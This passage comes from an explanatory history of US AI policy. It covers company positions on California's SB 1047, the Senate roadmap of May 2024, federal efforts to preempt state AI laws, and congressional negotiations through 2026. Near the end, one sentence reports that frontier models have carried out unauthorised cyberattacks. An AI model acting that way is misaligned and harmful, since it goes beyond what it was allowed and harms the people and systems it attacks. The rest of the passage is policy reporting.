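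The bill did not require a licence, so it was less strict than the regulation Altman had proposed to the Senate in May 2023. If Ng was right about the largest companies, they should have welcomed the bill.

| Participant in the Senate's discussions | Position in 2023 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | License the most capable models | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Require safety tests before release | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious approval |
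| Meta | Allow open release | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Avoid heavy regulation | Opposed |
| Elon Musk | Pause the largest training runs | Supported |
| Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Require proof of safety | Supported |
| Andrew Ng | Regulate applications | Opposed |
| SAG-AFTRA | Protect performers from digital copies | Supported |

Most of the large companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, on 21 August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Meta argued that developers would hesitate to release open models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them.

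Anthropic's letters are harder to classify. In July the company offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and focused the bill on punishing developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety rules in advance. This was a retreat from Amodei's testimony a year earlier that models should have to pass tests before the public could use them. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain.

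The bill also divided supporters of regulation. Mozilla and EleutherAI raised concerns about its effect on open models. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the House, thought it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected discrimination and misinformation. Haven had made a similar criticism of the December forum. Ng's suspicion of non-profits also drew on a real case. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and had a stake in a company that tests AI systems for safety. He gave up the stake after critics pointed this out.

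Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. OpenAI had opposed it, saying that rules should be federal. But when the company asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, it proposed replacing them with a voluntary partnership with the government. In May, Altman, who had suggested a licensing agency two years earlier, told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

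Anthropic was more consistent. It endorsed SB 53, California's lighter replacement. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused it in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". SB 53's lighter treatment of small companies counts against the charge that Anthropic wanted to keep out start-ups, though the law could still burden a rival nearly as large as Anthropic. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. It asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they followed equivalent federal or European ones. New York's governor brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law before signing it in December 2025, by which time both companies said they supported it.

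In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that supported one national policy instead of varying state laws. Andreessen and Altman had disagreed about licensing in 2023, but Andreessen's firm and Altman's colleague Brockman were now funding the same campaign. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours AI safeguards.

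This record suggests that interests explain which laws companies will accept better than they explain what executives believe about the danger. OpenAI continued to warn about catastrophic risk while opposing a modest law to reduce it. Russell's charge fits the investors best. Ng's fits the companies poorly, because most of them tried to stop a burdensome law when a legislature proposed one. But the episode does not rule out the motive Ng described, since a company might want a federal licence it had helped to design and still oppose a state bill that exposed it to lawsuits.

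### The roadmap of May 2024

On 15 May 2024, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap based on the nine forums. It made recommendations to Senate committees but contained no bill.

The roadmap's most specific proposal was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, as soon as possible. The figure came from a 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. The roadmap asked committees to investigate most of the disputes from the forums.

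| Dispute | What committees were to do | What the roadmap left open |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms or catastrophic risk | Look for gaps in existing law, consider a ban on social scoring and develop a way to manage risks based on what models can do | Which to deal with first |
| Open models | Study the effects of different ways of releasing a model | Whether to restrict any of them |
| Licences | Work out when the law should require an evaluation before release | Who would judge the result, and whether a model could fail |
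| Liability | Consider whether developers, deployers and users needed clearer standards | Who should pay |
| Workers | Consult workers and unions, and support training | Whether employers must bargain over AI |
| Creators | Consider protecting people's voices and likenesses | Whether developers must pay for training data |

The senators did commit themselves on a few points. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, which Congress had failed to pass for years. They also asked for a standard on when to test models before release, which went further than Huddleston or Andreessen would have liked. Where nobody could measure a model's abilities directly, they suggested temporary substitutes, which could include a compute threshold.

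Researchers and advocates who had wanted binding rules were disappointed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who had attended a forum, objected that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. Her institute and other civil society groups published an alternative "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that the closed forums had given industry too much weight and that the roadmap would send public money to companies that already dominated AI. They wanted Congress to require companies to show that their systems were safe, and to strengthen privacy, civil rights, labour and competition law.

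The critics were right that the four senators gave a precise sum for research but only vague instructions on everything else. The research funding was the easiest part to agree on, because companies wanted the money and so did university researchers, including some who favoured strict regulation. Acemoglu himself had asked for public funding, though for AI that would help workers. A licensing requirement or a duty to bargain would have divided the senators' own parties.

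Even the spending target was only a recommendation, and Congress did not provide the full sum the following year. Schumer had decided against one comprehensive law and expected committees to advance separate bills as they became ready. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, where Hewitt and others had asked for urgent action. None became law before that November's election. Existing law remained in force by default. This was close to what Huddleston had recommended, but the Senate had never voted to adopt her view.

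### The fight over state laws

When Congress failed to act, the states became the main source of AI rules, and companies asked Congress to override them. IBM had asked for such preemption in 2023, when there were far fewer state AI laws.

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on states enforcing most laws regulating AI into President Trump's budget bill, which passed the House by one vote in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband, partly to fit the special rules for budget bills. States that wanted a share would have had to suspend their AI laws.

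Marsha Blackburn's home state, Tennessee, had passed a law against voice cloning. She and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the proposed federal ban on state AI regulation, with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. She then abandoned it because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

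People who had argued with each other in 2023 joined in opposing the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Civil rights groups wanted to keep state laws on discrimination, unions wanted protection from workplace surveillance, and creators wanted control over their voices and faces. Groups worried about catastrophe wanted states to be able to regulate frontier models. Amodei, whose company would be subject to those rules, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general objected to their states losing powers.

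These allies could disagree about what a good AI law would contain as long as they agreed that states should be free to write one. That made the coalition much easier to build than a majority for licensing or for a right to sue. The vote makes senators' support for state regulation look stronger than it was, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was certain to fail.

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were seeking another way to preempt enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach a preemption measure to the annual defence bill, but the final bill left it out.

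Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. The order named and criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, so it threatened rules on present harms as well as on frontier models. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

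An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. But the administration can also help stop a state bill by threatening it, without a lawsuit. In 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill on frontier AI. It failed in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join that chamber.

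Other states were less cautious. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. New York had already enacted the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

The 99–1 vote had shown that senators would not override state laws without a federal replacement. Later bills therefore paired preemption with federal safety rules. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

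It also split the Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation, and said a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. The disagreement was partly about timing, because a Democrat who expected to win the next election had less reason to give up state laws for a modest federal one.

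In September the Senate came closer to the proposals of 2023 than it had in three years. Its Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill on catastrophic risk. Under the terms reported by Reuters and relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

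Cruz, who had led the 2025 campaign to suspend state regulation, was now discussing a federal blocking power that resembled part of Altman's original licensing plan. But the government would have to find a danger before it could use that power, which Bengio had wanted to avoid.

Negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The negotiators had published no text when the talks stalled later that month. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that the committee could not consider a bill until after the election.

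*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Their alliance had outlasted the 2023 hearings, but it could not overcome the lack of consensus in Congress or Trump's opposition to regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both obstacles the same day.

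The leaders of the House did not agree that Congress should regulate AI, the one point on which everyone at Schumer's first forum had raised a hand. In NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Like Casado in 2023, he feared that a moratorium on development would end the country's lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to act immediately.

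The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360). Democrats won control of both chambers in November. They plan bills on independent testing, liability and the effect of data centres on electricity costs, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). Schumer, who expects to become majority leader again, named electricity costs among his priorities. Lofgren is seeking to chair the House Science Committee. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI, which Altman and Marcus had proposed in 2023.

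Senators are also repeating the argument over procedure that led Schumer to hold the forums. One senator has proposed a select committee on AI, while Democrats debate how to set rules quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Such a committee could bring the competing bills together, but its members would still have to choose between the positions the roadmap left open.

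Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) noted that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks since the 2023 forums. The new majority will have an advantage over the forums' hosts because senators can question companies about those incidents instead of asking for a p(doom). Committee chairs can also compel executives to appear. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants executives to testify under oath.

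Trump can veto whatever the Democrats pass, and he has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could produce that support, or that Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. But Republicans tried to pass preemption this way twice in 2025, first in the budget bill and then in the defence bill, and failed both times.
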